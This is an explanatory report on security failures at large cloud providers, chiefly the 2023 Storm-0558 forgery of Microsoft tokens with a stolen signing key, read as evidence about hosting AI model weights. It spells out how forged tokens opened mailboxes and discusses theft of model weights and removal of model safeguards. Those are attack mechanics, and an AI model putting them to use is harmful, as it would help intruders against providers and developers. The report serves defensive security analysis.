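# Security failures at large cloud providers as evidence about trusting them with AI model weights

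## What a customer entrusts to a cloud provider

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A company that needs fifty servers for a week can request them from a provider, have them within minutes and pay for the time it uses. The largest providers, called hyperscalers, rent out computing from very large data centres worldwide. The main ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. Banks, hospitals, government departments and the developers of frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) store data on these companies' machines. The AI developers' most valuable possession is a set of files that would fit on a few hard drives.

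A provider in this position is a custodian, a party that holds something valuable for its owner and could lose, leak or misuse it. AWS opened its storage service in 2006, and hyperscalers have had some public failures in the about twenty years since. Those failures are among the best evidence outsiders have about how well the same companies would protect an AI model. To interpret that evidence, it helps to know roughly how a cloud works, especially which parts a customer cannot see.

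Some customers rent a bare machine and install everything themselves. Others buy a finished service, such as email or a database, where the provider runs all the software and the customer supplies only the data. The more the provider runs, the less the customer can inspect. Under what providers call "shared responsibility", the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the underlying software, and customers secure what they put on top, including their own passwords and permission settings. Many well-known cloud breaches were failures in the customer's part, typically because somebody left a storage folder open to the whole internet. Those breaches are weak evidence about the provider, which should be judged as a custodian by failures in the parts it secures.

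Renting is cheap partly because many customers share the same service. Each customer gets its own area, called a tenant, and the separation between tenants is mostly software.

### One request, from login to disk

When an engineer at an AI company wants to start a machine in the cloud and load a model onto it, she types her password and confirms the login on her phone. The provider's identity service checks both and sends back a token, which other services accept as proof of who she is. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

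A typical token is a short piece of text giving her identity, her tenant and an expiry time, with a digital signature at the end. The identity service computes the signature from the text using a signing key, which it keeps secret. Any other service can check the result against a matching public key, and if anyone has altered a single character of the text, the check fails. The arrangement is fast, since the other services need not contact the identity service each time. But whoever holds the signing key can forge a token for any user it covers, with no need of her password or her phone. In 2023 intruders whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did exactly this to Microsoft's customers. (AWS works somewhat differently: the engineer's software uses a temporary secret to sign each request separately, so a copied request is of little use for making another. AWS still has to issue and check those secrets.)

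The customer can insist on strong passwords, but it cannot see where the provider keeps the signing key, who has handled it, or whether every service actually checks the signature. Good practice is to keep such a key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses the key internally and is designed never to release it. An intruder who gains the right to send requests to the HSM can still have it sign forgeries for as long as the access lasts, but should not be able to take the key and continue forging after the provider cuts off that access.

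The engineer's request now goes, with her token, to the control plane, the provider's management systems that create, configure and grant access to customers' resources. The control plane checks the token, looks up the permissions that her company's administrators have set, and picks a physical server with spare capacity. Because it creates and deletes resources for every customer, it has authority over all of them. A customer that sets all its own permissions correctly can still be exposed if a forgotten route into the control plane skips the check, and the customer can search for such a route only by probing from outside.

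A program called a hypervisor divides the chosen server into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Many services instead use containers, which are packaged programs that each have their own view of files and network but share the core of the host's operating system. Containers start faster and use less memory, but they are less isolated, since one flaw in the shared core may let an attacker into all of them. Large AI jobs usually occupy whole servers, and sometimes whole buildings, so they are less exposed than a small web shop to a hostile customer on the same machine, but they still depend on the provider's control plane.

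The hypervisor runs underneath the customer's software, and on an ordinary server whoever controls it can read the customer's memory without leaving a trace the customer could find. Chip makers now sell a partial remedy called "confidential computing", in which the processor encrypts memory so that the host cannot read it and issues a signed statement of what it is running. The customer must then trust the chip maker and whoever set the system up instead.

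Finally, the virtual machine requests the model's files from the storage service. The files are encrypted on disk, and the storage service gets the keys to decrypt them from a key-management service, which keeps its master keys in HSMs. Encryption protects the files if someone steals a disk, but not if an attacker presents a forged or stolen token that the service accepts, because the service then decrypts the files as it would for their owner. Some customers hold the master keys themselves, outside the provider's reach. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because on ordinary hardware the chips that run a model need its weights unencrypted.

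The provider logs all of this, and the customer can read only the entries the provider makes available. Outside auditors' certificates offer some assurance, but auditors mostly check a sample of cases to see whether staff followed a written procedure, which falls short of establishing that no one gained unauthorized access.

### Competence, good faith and candour

To say that a customer "trusts" its provider can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

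Competence is the ability to keep intruders out and to detect any who get in. Good faith means that the provider itself does not look at or copy what it holds. Candour means telling the customer promptly and fully when something has gone wrong. A company can have any of these without the others. For example, a provider with strong defences might still play down a break-in to its customers.

Nearly all public incidents are evidence about a provider's competence and candour. An outsider breaks in, or a researcher shows that they could have, and the provider then explains what happened, well or badly, early or late. Such cases give almost no information about whether the provider would take a customer's files for itself. Few thefts of that kind have been proven, but this alone is not very reassuring, because a provider that copied files would also control the logs. Incentives are a better reason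 to expect good faith. Taking a customer's trade secrets is illegal, would require many employees to stay silent, and would scare off the provider's other customers if exposed. That argument seems strong for ordinary data, but weaker when the data is worth billions and the provider sells a rival product.

When a provider's employee steals for private gain or for a foreign state, the company has failed to control its own staff. This is a failure of competence, even though it looks like bad faith, because the company did not choose the theft.

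### What model weights are

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random values and repeatedly makes small adjustments to them to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model. The program that does the arithmetic is comparatively short, and something close to it is public for many model designs.

The size of a model's weight files is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers of closed frontier models mostly keep the count secret, but a model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes at two bytes each, or one terabyte in the one-byte format that developers often use for serving. Even a model several times larger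 would take up only several terabytes, which ordinary office storage can hold. The snapshots that developers save during training are several times bigger because they also include working data for resuming the run, which a thief doesn't need.

Model weights are far easier to copy than to produce. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, and about 44 hours at a hundred megabits per second, the speed of a decent home line. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first six months of 2026. That sum covers more than one model and many failed experiments, so the weights of a single model cost less.

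Weights are harder to steal than email in one respect. A random tenth of a model's weights is close to useless, while a thief who gets into a tenth of a company's mailboxes can read all the mail in them.

Weights differ from other secrets because their owner cannot undo the theft. A customer can change a stolen password, and a provider can withdraw a stolen signing key so that its services stop accepting the signatures. These remedies work because the stolen secret is useful only with a system that can be changed to reject it. Weights run on any sufficiently large computer, without a connection to the developer. A single server with eight AI chips of 192 gigabytes each has room for the trillion-weight model in its one-byte form. The developer can sue a thief it manages to identify, but it cannot switch off the stolen copy. That copy also runs without the safeguards the developer operates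 around the model, such as filters on dangerous requests and the power to close an abusive account, and a thief with modest skill can train away much of the caution built into the model itself. Better models will erode the stolen model's commercial value, probably within a year or two, but it will remain just as useful for doing harm.

### Who runs on whose machines

Few leading AI developers own all the machines they use. The most detailed disclosure of late 2026 is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before offering its shares to the public. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company's three main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it also has deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic's own software spreads the work across these providers and four families of chip.

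All four of those hosts build their own models. Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, Microsoft has its MAI series and SpaceX has Grok. Forlini quotes Anthropic warning investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and could "gain insight" into how its business runs. The warning concerns business information, such as how much computing Anthropic needs, and does not accuse anyone of planning to copy weights. All three companies also invest in Anthropic and buy its products, so they have reasons to want it to do well. SpaceX's model-building and hosting businesses are especially close together. Its prospectus, in a passage reproduced in May by the software developer Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at the Colossus II data centre while renting capacity to Anthropic across Colossus and Colossus II.

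It would be expensive for Anthropic to leave a cloud provider it was unhappy with. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports the minimum payments to which the company's amended filing commits it. Microsoft is due $44.9 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Google $121.3 billion. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the providers deliver it. The SpaceX agreements that Willison quotes are easier to leave, because either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

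OpenAI has spread its work across cloud providers at least as widely. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) listed its providers as Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud. CoreWeave is a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips, and neither it nor Oracle has released a frontier model that competes with OpenAI's. When OpenAI announced its AWS partnership, it said that all the capacity should be in place before the end of 2026 and cited Amazon's experience of running such systems "securely, reliably, and at scale". Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and keeps a licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. Because Microsoft already has broad rights to use what OpenAI makes, the possibility that it might secretly take a model is less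 of a worry for OpenAI than it would be for Anthropic.

Smaller and newer hosts are also multiplying. Kahn notes that Anthropic has contracts with Nscale and Lambda. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reports that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal in August with Volta, a cloud company that had just launched. OpenAI (2026) says it agreed in January to take 750 megawatts of computing from the chip maker Cerebras, and Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that it agreed in November to take 457 megawatts from a provider called TensorWave.

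OpenAI and Anthropic are also moving towards sites of their own, in a loose sense. OpenAI has leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct and presents it as a way to depend less on competitors. Forlini reports that outside partners will still secure its buildings and power and manage its data centres day to day.

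Nobody outside these companies can tell from the contracts where a particular model's weights are on a particular day. A developer might train its newest model at one site and send only older ones elsewhere. But any machine running a model for users must hold the model's weights in memory, or a share of them if several machines run it together. OpenAI has offered its models through all three major American clouds since October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026), so at least three hyperscalers probably have working copies in their data centres. Each of these hyperscalers also builds its own models.

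## Signing keys and the 2023 theft from Microsoft

Files in a cloud are no safer than the key that signs the provider's tokens. In the best-documented theft of such a key, the group Storm-0558 (which Microsoft has called Antique Typhoon since 2024) used a stolen Microsoft key in May and June 2023 to forge tokens and read the email of American officials and others. Microsoft believes the group is based in China and conducts espionage. Most of what outsiders know comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of American officials and private security experts, interviewed Microsoft, rival providers, victims and investigators.

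### How an application checks a token

The stolen key was an RSA signing key. In RSA, the public key is two numbers, n and e, and the signing key is a third number, d. The key pair's creator multiplies two large secret primes to get n and uses the same primes to compute d. No publicly known method can recover d from n and e alone at the key sizes large providers use.

1. Once the user has logged in, the identity service writes the text of the token. The text gives the user, the tenant, the issuer (the identity system vouching for the user), the audience (the application the token is for), an expiry time and an identifier for the signing key.
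2. The identity service condenses the text into a digest, a number h of fixed length that changes if anyone alters a character. It pads the digest to a standard form and computes the signature s = h^d mod n, which is the remainder after dividing h^d by n.
3. The application that receives the token looks up the key's identifier in the provider's published list of public keys.
4. The application computes s^e mod n. If the result matches its own digest of the text, someone holding d signed exactly that text.
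5. The application checks the expiry time, the audience, and whether the issuer named in the token is one that this key may sign for.

Verifying a signature proves only that the signer held one of the listed keys. If the developers omit the issuer check, the application will accept a valid signature made with the wrong key.

Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains that servers on different networks can verify a token this way without sharing a list of the tokens that the identity service has issued. But without that list, they can't check whether the service issued a particular token. A thief who has d can therefore create tokens that every application that trusts the key will accept as genuine, and can choose even their expiry time.

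*Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the cloud security company Wiz, compares a signing key with the key that proves a website's identity. A thief who stole the key for google.com would still have to impersonate one of Google's servers to make much use of it, whereas a stolen signing key gives direct access to any account it covers. Wiz also notes that tokens are forged offline, so the customer's record of issued tokens contains no trace of the forgery.

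Changing a victim's password doesn't stop a thief who has a signing key, because the thief doesn't need the password. The provider has to withdraw the stolen key from its published list of valid keys, and every application has to stop using old copies of that list. Microsoft advises developers to refresh their copies at least once a day. To limit the damage from an unnoticed theft, providers also replace their keys regularly, a practice called rotation, and use different keys for different groups of users. In 2023 Microsoft's rotation had stopped, and a flaw allowed a key for one group of users to work for another.

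### A consumer key that opened company mail

Microsoft has two identity systems. One handles personal accounts, such as those for Outlook.com, and its design is more than twenty years old. The other, Azure Active Directory (now called Entra ID), handles company and government accounts. Each system has its own signing keys, and a token signed with a key for personal accounts should never open an organisation's mailbox.

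Microsoft created the stolen key for its consumer system in 2016. Wiz found that the key's certificate ran from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, and according to the Board, Microsoft meant to retire the key in March 2021. By then the enterprise system rotated its keys automatically, but staff still rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a major cloud outage in 2021 that Microsoft linked to this manual process, the company stopped manual rotation altogether, although the automatic replacement was not ready. It also had no alarm to warn the responsible team that an active key was getting old.

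The 2016 key stayed on the published list for more than two years after its planned retirement. Microsoft has described it as "inactive", meaning that its own systems no longer signed new tokens with it. Providers often leave an old key on the list so that tokens already signed with it keep working until those tokens expire. But as long as the key is on the list, applications will also accept new tokens signed with it.

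With that key alone, a thief could have forged logins to personal accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes a separate mistake that exposed organisations' email. Customers wanted to build applications that accepted both personal and work accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft introduced a shared endpoint, a web address from which an application could download consumer and enterprise public keys together. Microsoft told developers in its documentation to check which kind of key had signed which kind of token. It also supplied code libraries for verifying signatures, but did not update them to make this check automatically.

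Microsoft's own mail developers switched to the shared endpoint in 2022. They wrongly assumed that the libraries did all the necessary checking, so they added no check of their own. From then on, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted tokens for company and government accounts even if a consumer key had signed them.

If Storm-0558 stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the group could not yet have used it to read organisations' email through this flaw. That became possible in 2022, when a different team changed how the mail system looked up keys. Microsoft doesn't know when the group noticed. It told the Board that the group might have discovered the flaw by trial and error, and had been working out in test tenants how to get round Microsoft's security measures.

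### From forged token to mailbox

According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the group used the key to forge tokens, which Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's email, accepted as proof of a login. The group then obtained a second token, for Exchange Online, from a part of Outlook Web Access that issues further tokens. This second token was genuine in the sense that Microsoft's own software had issued it.

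A design flaw also let the group renew its access without forging another login, because the part of the system that issued these tokens would accept an earlier token as grounds for issuing a new one. The group then used scripts to download messages, attachments and whole conversations, and could send its requests through proxy servers to disguise where they came from.

After the State Department reported suspicious access on 16 June, Microsoft's analysts at first mistook the forged tokens for real ones stolen from infected devices. They then found that the access matched no token in the enterprise identity system's logs, and suspected that the group had stolen an enterprise key. They eventually traced the signatures to the consumer key.

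The Board's dates for the end of the intrusion don't fit together. In its timeline, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June but discovered the forgery only on 26 June. For 24 June the Board cites an anonymous source and Microsoft's July analysis, but the analysis doesn't contain that date. Microsoft wrote that it closed the renewal flaw on 26 June, blocked tokens signed with the key in Outlook Web Access on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the remaining consumer tokens on 3 July. Wiz checked archived copies of the public key list and found that the old key was removed between 27 June and 5 July, which supports Microsoft's version. The 24 June date is probably a mistake, unless it refers to an earlier step that Microsoft didn't publish. If it is a mistake, the intruders had two or three more days than the Board's timeline implies.

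### Whose email they read

Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, many of which belonged to people connected with those organisations. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. Outside the United States, the group reached four government bodies, four educational organisations, and three private companies or similar organisations.

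The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and it had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing for the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing that June. Both the Board and Microsoft think the group picked its targets carefully. It could have entered essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, but it entered accounts at only 22 organisations.

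The number of victims is more reliable than such numbers usually are. Microsoft's systems had stopped signing with the 2016 key, so after finding the forgery its investigators could treat every new signature from that key as the intruders' work. But they could search only the logs that still existed. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, about a month before its investigation began. The Board heard that there may have been earlier access that the logs no longer showed, because the standard practice was to keep them for 30 days. Microsoft's list of proxy servers from the campaign includes one that it first saw in use on 9 March, but this is weak evidence of an earlier start because the group may have been using the server for something else.

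### How the key got out

Microsoft has not established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. The evidence shows only that it happened after Microsoft created the key in 2016 and before the forgeries of 2023.

The theory that Microsoft favours starts with an acquisition. In April 2020 it completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on 5G and other network technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer, whom it had targeted for expertise in that field. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which worked from the compromised device. The group captured one of the engineer's tokens and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that employee. (Replaying a captured token is much less powerful than forging one, because the token covers a single user and soon expires.)

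This intrusion lasted from April to August 2021. The group read documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for material on identity systems and Azure management. Microsoft also believes the group obtained sensitive authentication data. But the signing system was on an isolated network, where staff could not use email or browse the web, and Microsoft's policy was that keys should never leave that network. A break-in on the corporate network therefore does not by itself explain the theft.

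In September 2023 Microsoft proposed an explanation of how the attackers could have obtained the key. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory. Such snapshots should leave out secrets, but Microsoft said a race condition (an error that depends on the exact timing of events) had allowed the key into this one. Staff had then moved the snapshot to a debugging area on the corporate network, and the tools that scan for stray credentials had missed the key. The compromised engineer's account had access to that area.

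Wiz praised Microsoft's openness but wrote in its *Storm-0558 Update* that the explanation "raises as many questions as it answers". In March 2024, Microsoft publicly corrected a crucial part of that explanation, acknowledging that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It also said that the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the isolated network, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft kept a looser version of the theory as its leading hypothesis, in which unspecified "operational errors" let the key out and Storm-0558 found it through the engineer's account.

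The evidence for that version is circumstantial. The group was inside the corporate network in 2021, was interested in identity systems, and controlled an account that could reach the debugging area. Microsoft also told the Board that it knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network before 2023. But nobody has found a copy of the key outside the signing system, or a log of anyone taking it. The same facts would also fit an intrusion that Microsoft never noticed, or a theft before 2021.

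Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen. They included an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it, and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had occurred, prove that it could no longer occur in the same way, and prove that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into the signing system and considers an insider unlikely. Nine months after the discovery, it had not established which hypothesis, if any, was correct.

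Microsoft appears to have disclosed nothing more about the cause since. When its president, Brad Smith, was questioned about the key at a congressional hearing in June 2024, he said that the company's hypothesis had "changed over time" but offered no new explanation, according to TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures*. That September TechTarget reported that the investigation was continuing. In April 2025 Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on its security programme, still referred to methods that "we suspect" the group used. The online summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), from the same programme, doesn't mention the theft.

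A company that doesn't know how a thief got in cannot be sure that it has closed the route. Microsoft argued in July 2023 that it had already hardened its systems against the methods it thought possible. The group returned to phishing as soon as the stolen key stopped working, which is some evidence for Microsoft's claim. TechRadar's *Microsoft still isn't sure how Chinese hackers got access to its systems* also quotes the company as having "no indications" that the group used any other signing key.

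That is fairly good evidence that Storm-0558 had no second working key that it was willing to use. It is weaker evidence about what else the group took, and the Board regards it as unresolved whether other keys and sensitive data were stolen. Microsoft also replaced the other consumer keys that were valid at the time, so any stolen copies of those should now be useless. But the new keys could be stolen the same way if the original route is still open.

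### What else the key could have opened

Microsoft initially described the incident as an attack on email, but in July 2023 Wiz argued that the same key could have given access to many other applications. Its researchers examined the lists of public keys that Microsoft publishes for different kinds of application, and used the Internet Archive to find a key that had disappeared at the right time. The fingerprint of that key matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The researchers then worked out which applications relied on a list containing the key.

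| Accounts the application accepts | Could the key forge a login, according to Wiz? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes |
| Personal and work accounts | Yes for personal accounts, and for work accounts if the developer had left out the issuer check |
| Work accounts from any organisation | Only if the developer had set the application to use the shared list |
| Work accounts from one organisation | No |

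The analysis covers version 2.0 of Microsoft's login system; applications on version 1.0 did not use the key. Even so, Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable, including Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams and other companies' applications that let people log in with a Microsoft account. Wiz also warned that an intruder could have used a forged login to create a separate access key or a back door in an application, either of which would keep working after Microsoft withdrew the signing key.

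Microsoft replied that Wiz had described "hypothetical attack scenarios" whose outcomes Microsoft had not observed in practice, according to Channel Futures' *Wiz Microsoft cyberattack posed greater risk to more users*. Microsoft said it had seen the group use forged tokens only on Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. That does not contradict Wiz's technical claim, which was about what the key could do, and Wiz thanked Microsoft's staff for helping to check the analysis.

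The Board later agreed with Wiz that Storm-0558 could have used the key against other Microsoft cloud applications, and against other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft to identify users. Some of these applications were designed to trust the key because they accepted personal accounts, while others trusted it by mistake because their code checked tokens badly. The Board reported that Microsoft was confident, based on log analysis and on tracking the group directly, that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online, and that Microsoft believed the group had limited itself to avoid detection.

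Microsoft's confidence is reasonable for services that it runs and logs, but less so for other companies' applications. An attacker presents a forged token directly to such an application, which can check the signature against a saved copy of the key list without contacting Microsoft. Any evidence of the forgery would then be in the application's own logs, and Wiz found that most applications did not record which key had signed a token. A large campaign against these applications would probably have been discovered some other way, but a few careful intrusions might not have been.

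A stolen key threatens model weights most if it gives access to the control plane or the storage service. Neither Wiz nor the Board lists Azure's control plane or bulk storage among the systems at risk from the key stolen from Microsoft. A developer could still have been exposed indirectly, for example through an internal tool that accepted Microsoft logins without checking them properly and had permission to read the weight files.

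## Whether the theft was preventable, and what Microsoft has repaired

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in March 2024 that the intrusion, meaning Storm-0558's use of the stolen key, "should never have occurred". Nobody knows how the group stole the key, so it's unclear whether Microsoft could have prevented the theft.

### What would have stopped the intrusion

The Board bases its case on steps Microsoft could have taken. If Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys by hand, or had finished the system for replacing them automatically, the 2016 key would no longer have been valid in 2023. The Board also lists an alarm for ageing keys, though an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. The argument about replacing keys is the strongest part of the case because it holds however Storm-0558 got the key. A thief with lasting access to the signing system could have taken the replacement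 keys too, but Storm-0558 went back to phishing when Microsoft withdrew the 2016 key, which suggests it had no such access.

If the mail system had rejected consumer keys, the group could not have entered mailboxes at the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other organisation. It could still have entered the 503 personal accounts.

The Board also thinks Microsoft would probably have stopped or noticed the attack on its own if it had looked for tokens that didn't match how its own software makes them. The Board argues that controls already in use at other providers could have blocked or exposed the attack.

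From there the Board went on to a larger conclusion, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It gave seven grounds:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not detect the loss of its key, and learned of the intrusion from a customer.
3. Other providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.
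5. It left an inaccurate explanation of the theft uncorrected for months.
6. A different state's hackers broke into its corporate email, as it disclosed in January 2024.
7. Its products are so widely used that it has to meet the highest standards.

The last of these is a reason to hold Microsoft to a high standard, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft fell short. Much of the argument depends on the third and sixth, because they turn one bad incident into a judgement about the company.

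### Eight mechanisms

The Board recommended eight mechanisms to all cloud providers. At least one major provider already used each of them, and the Board believes each would have helped prevent, limit or expose the 2023 intrusion.

Isolated key storage, for example in an HSM, is the only one of the eight aimed at the theft itself. If the key left Microsoft's signing network by mistake, as the company suspects, an HSM would probably have prevented that. The Board accepts that traditional HSMs may be impractical at some volumes, and asks for the same isolation by other means.

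When a provider rotates keys automatically, for example every month, a stolen key soon stops working. Giving each organisation its own key limits what a thief can reach with any one of them. Storm-0558 would then have needed 22 keys to enter 22 organisations.

With stateful tokens, the provider records every token it issues and refuses any it has no record of. This stops even a forged token with a valid signature, if the provider checks early enough. In 2023 the group exchanged its forged token for a second one issued by Microsoft's own software, so checking only the second token would have found nothing wrong. The method also doesn't work for other companies' applications that rely on the provider for logins.

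Some providers hide proprietary data in their tokens so they can detect forgeries that lack it. A thief can learn to copy this data, so the Board recommends it only as an additional means of detection.

Common libraries make every service check tokens with the same code. Microsoft used several libraries, which made correct checking harder to enforce and the repair more complicated. A mistake in a shared library affects every service that uses it, and the mail developers wrongly assumed that a Microsoft library made a check that it didn't make. But developers can then fix the mistake for all those services by correcting the library once.

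Bound tokens work only for one request or connection, so a copied token is useless. They would not have stopped the forgeries on their own, since someone who can sign tokens can usually bind a new one to their own connection. They might have made it harder for the group to break in during 2021, when it replayed an engineer's captured token. They would also have saved time in 2023, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting phones and other devices because Microsoft at first suspected ordinary token theft.

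Linkable tokens carry an identifier that ties them to the login they came from, and customers can see that identifier in their logs. A token that didn't come from a login might have stood out.

Official standards have moved some way towards these ideas. KPMG's summary of draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists the theft of a signing key as a separate threat. The draft still lets organisations choose between stateful and stateless designs.

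### How AWS and Oracle sign requests

The Board cited three providers as examples of better design. Google had rebuilt its identity system around stateful tokens, while AWS and Oracle have customers sign each request.

At AWS, every user or role has its own secret, K, which the customer's software never sends. According to AWS's public documentation, the software uses K to derive a narrower key in four steps. Each step uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key:

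- k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + K, date)
- k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
- k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
- k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")

The software then computes the signature as HMAC(k4, m), where m includes the time and a digest of the request. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker who intercepts a signed request can at most resend it within a short time. Stealing k4 would let them sign new requests, but only for one service, in one region, on one day.

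The Board says Oracle's cloud gives each customer's tenancy its own pair of keys. The customer signs each request with the private key, and Oracle needs only the public key to check it. A thief who copied every public key Oracle holds could not use them to forge requests. AWS's design lacks this advantage because AWS checks a request by computing the same code as the customer, so it has to guard the customers' secrets or something equivalent to them.

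In both designs, stealing one customer's key exposes only that customer. But an intruder who could change the provider's records of whose keys to accept could still get in.

The comparison with Microsoft is also less direct than the Board suggests. AWS and Oracle described how software sends commands to their clouds. Microsoft's stolen key signed tokens for people who log in through a browser, including to applications that other companies run. Those applications need portable proof of identity. Google is the better comparison because it also runs email and logins for both consumers and organisations.

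### The role of Microsoft's competitors

The Board heard from 20 organisations, including Google, AWS, Oracle and IBM. It cites only a meeting with the rival concerned for each description of a Microsoft rival's system. It reports no independent tests, and it didn't investigate the rivals' own failures as it investigated Microsoft's. Its statement that all other major providers had worked to address the theft of keys therefore rests mostly on what those providers said about themselves. The eight mechanisms are also drawn from more than one provider, and the Board doesn't say that any single provider had all of them, so it leaves open whether another company would have withstood the same attackers.

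This weakens the third ground but barely affects the finding that the intrusion was preventable. The facts about the old key, the halted rotation and the flaw in the mail system came from Microsoft. Brad Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report "without equivocation or hesitation" in his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024). Anyone who uses AWS or Oracle can also see how request signing works without relying on what those companies told the Board.

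Smith did object to the Board's membership at the hearing in June 2024, calling it "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of the company under review (The Record, *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks*, 2024). Representative Seth Magaziner replied that Microsoft's competitors had been recused from the findings, the final report and the recommendations (Miller, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2024).

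The Board's list of participants fits that reply. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, was the Board's regular deputy chair, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Safety Review Board*. She is not among the 12 members who took part, and Dmitri Alperovitch served as deputy chair instead. Eight of the 12 were government officials. The other four came from a bank, Verizon, a non-profit security organisation and a think tank, and none worked for a rival cloud provider.

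The closest thing to a remaining conflict of interest is Alperovitch's connection to CrowdStrike, which he co-founded. The company competes with Microsoft in security software and briefed the Board. The Board lists only current affiliations, so his entry names his think tank and not CrowdStrike. Robert Silvers, the Board's chair, told Lawfare that private members serve in a personal capacity and may not pass what they learn to their employers. Those rules protect a company's secrets but don't remove any bias a member has.

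Outside critics had raised the problem before Smith did. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), published a month before the Board finished its review, called for some full-time members and a robust public process for handling conflicts of interest. The Board had about five full-time staff and $2.8 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, while the agency that investigates American transport accidents had 400 staff and $153 million. The Board could question providers with those resources, but could hardly have audited four of them.

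### Midnight Blizzard and the argument about culture

The Board's second piece of evidence was an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to Microsoft, the group began in late November 2023 by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It got into an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication (a second check, such as a phone prompt), so a guessed password was enough. Through that account it took over an old test application with broad access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used that access to read the mailboxes of staff, including senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams.

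Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. In March it added that the group had also reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the stolen emails were correspondence with government officials. At the hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson said that basic security tools, which Microsoft had not switched on, would have stopped the intrusion.

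Blaming "culture" adds to a list of missing controls only if it explains failures that the list doesn't. Midnight Blizzard is a useful test because it had almost nothing in common technically with the 2023 theft. The attackers were different, they didn't forge a Microsoft signature, and the weak point was a forgotten test account. But in both cases, Microsoft left something old and powerful in place, and nobody was responsible for removing it. The Board saw the same priorities in Microsoft's decision to stop rotating keys after an outage, which put the service's availability ahead of its security.

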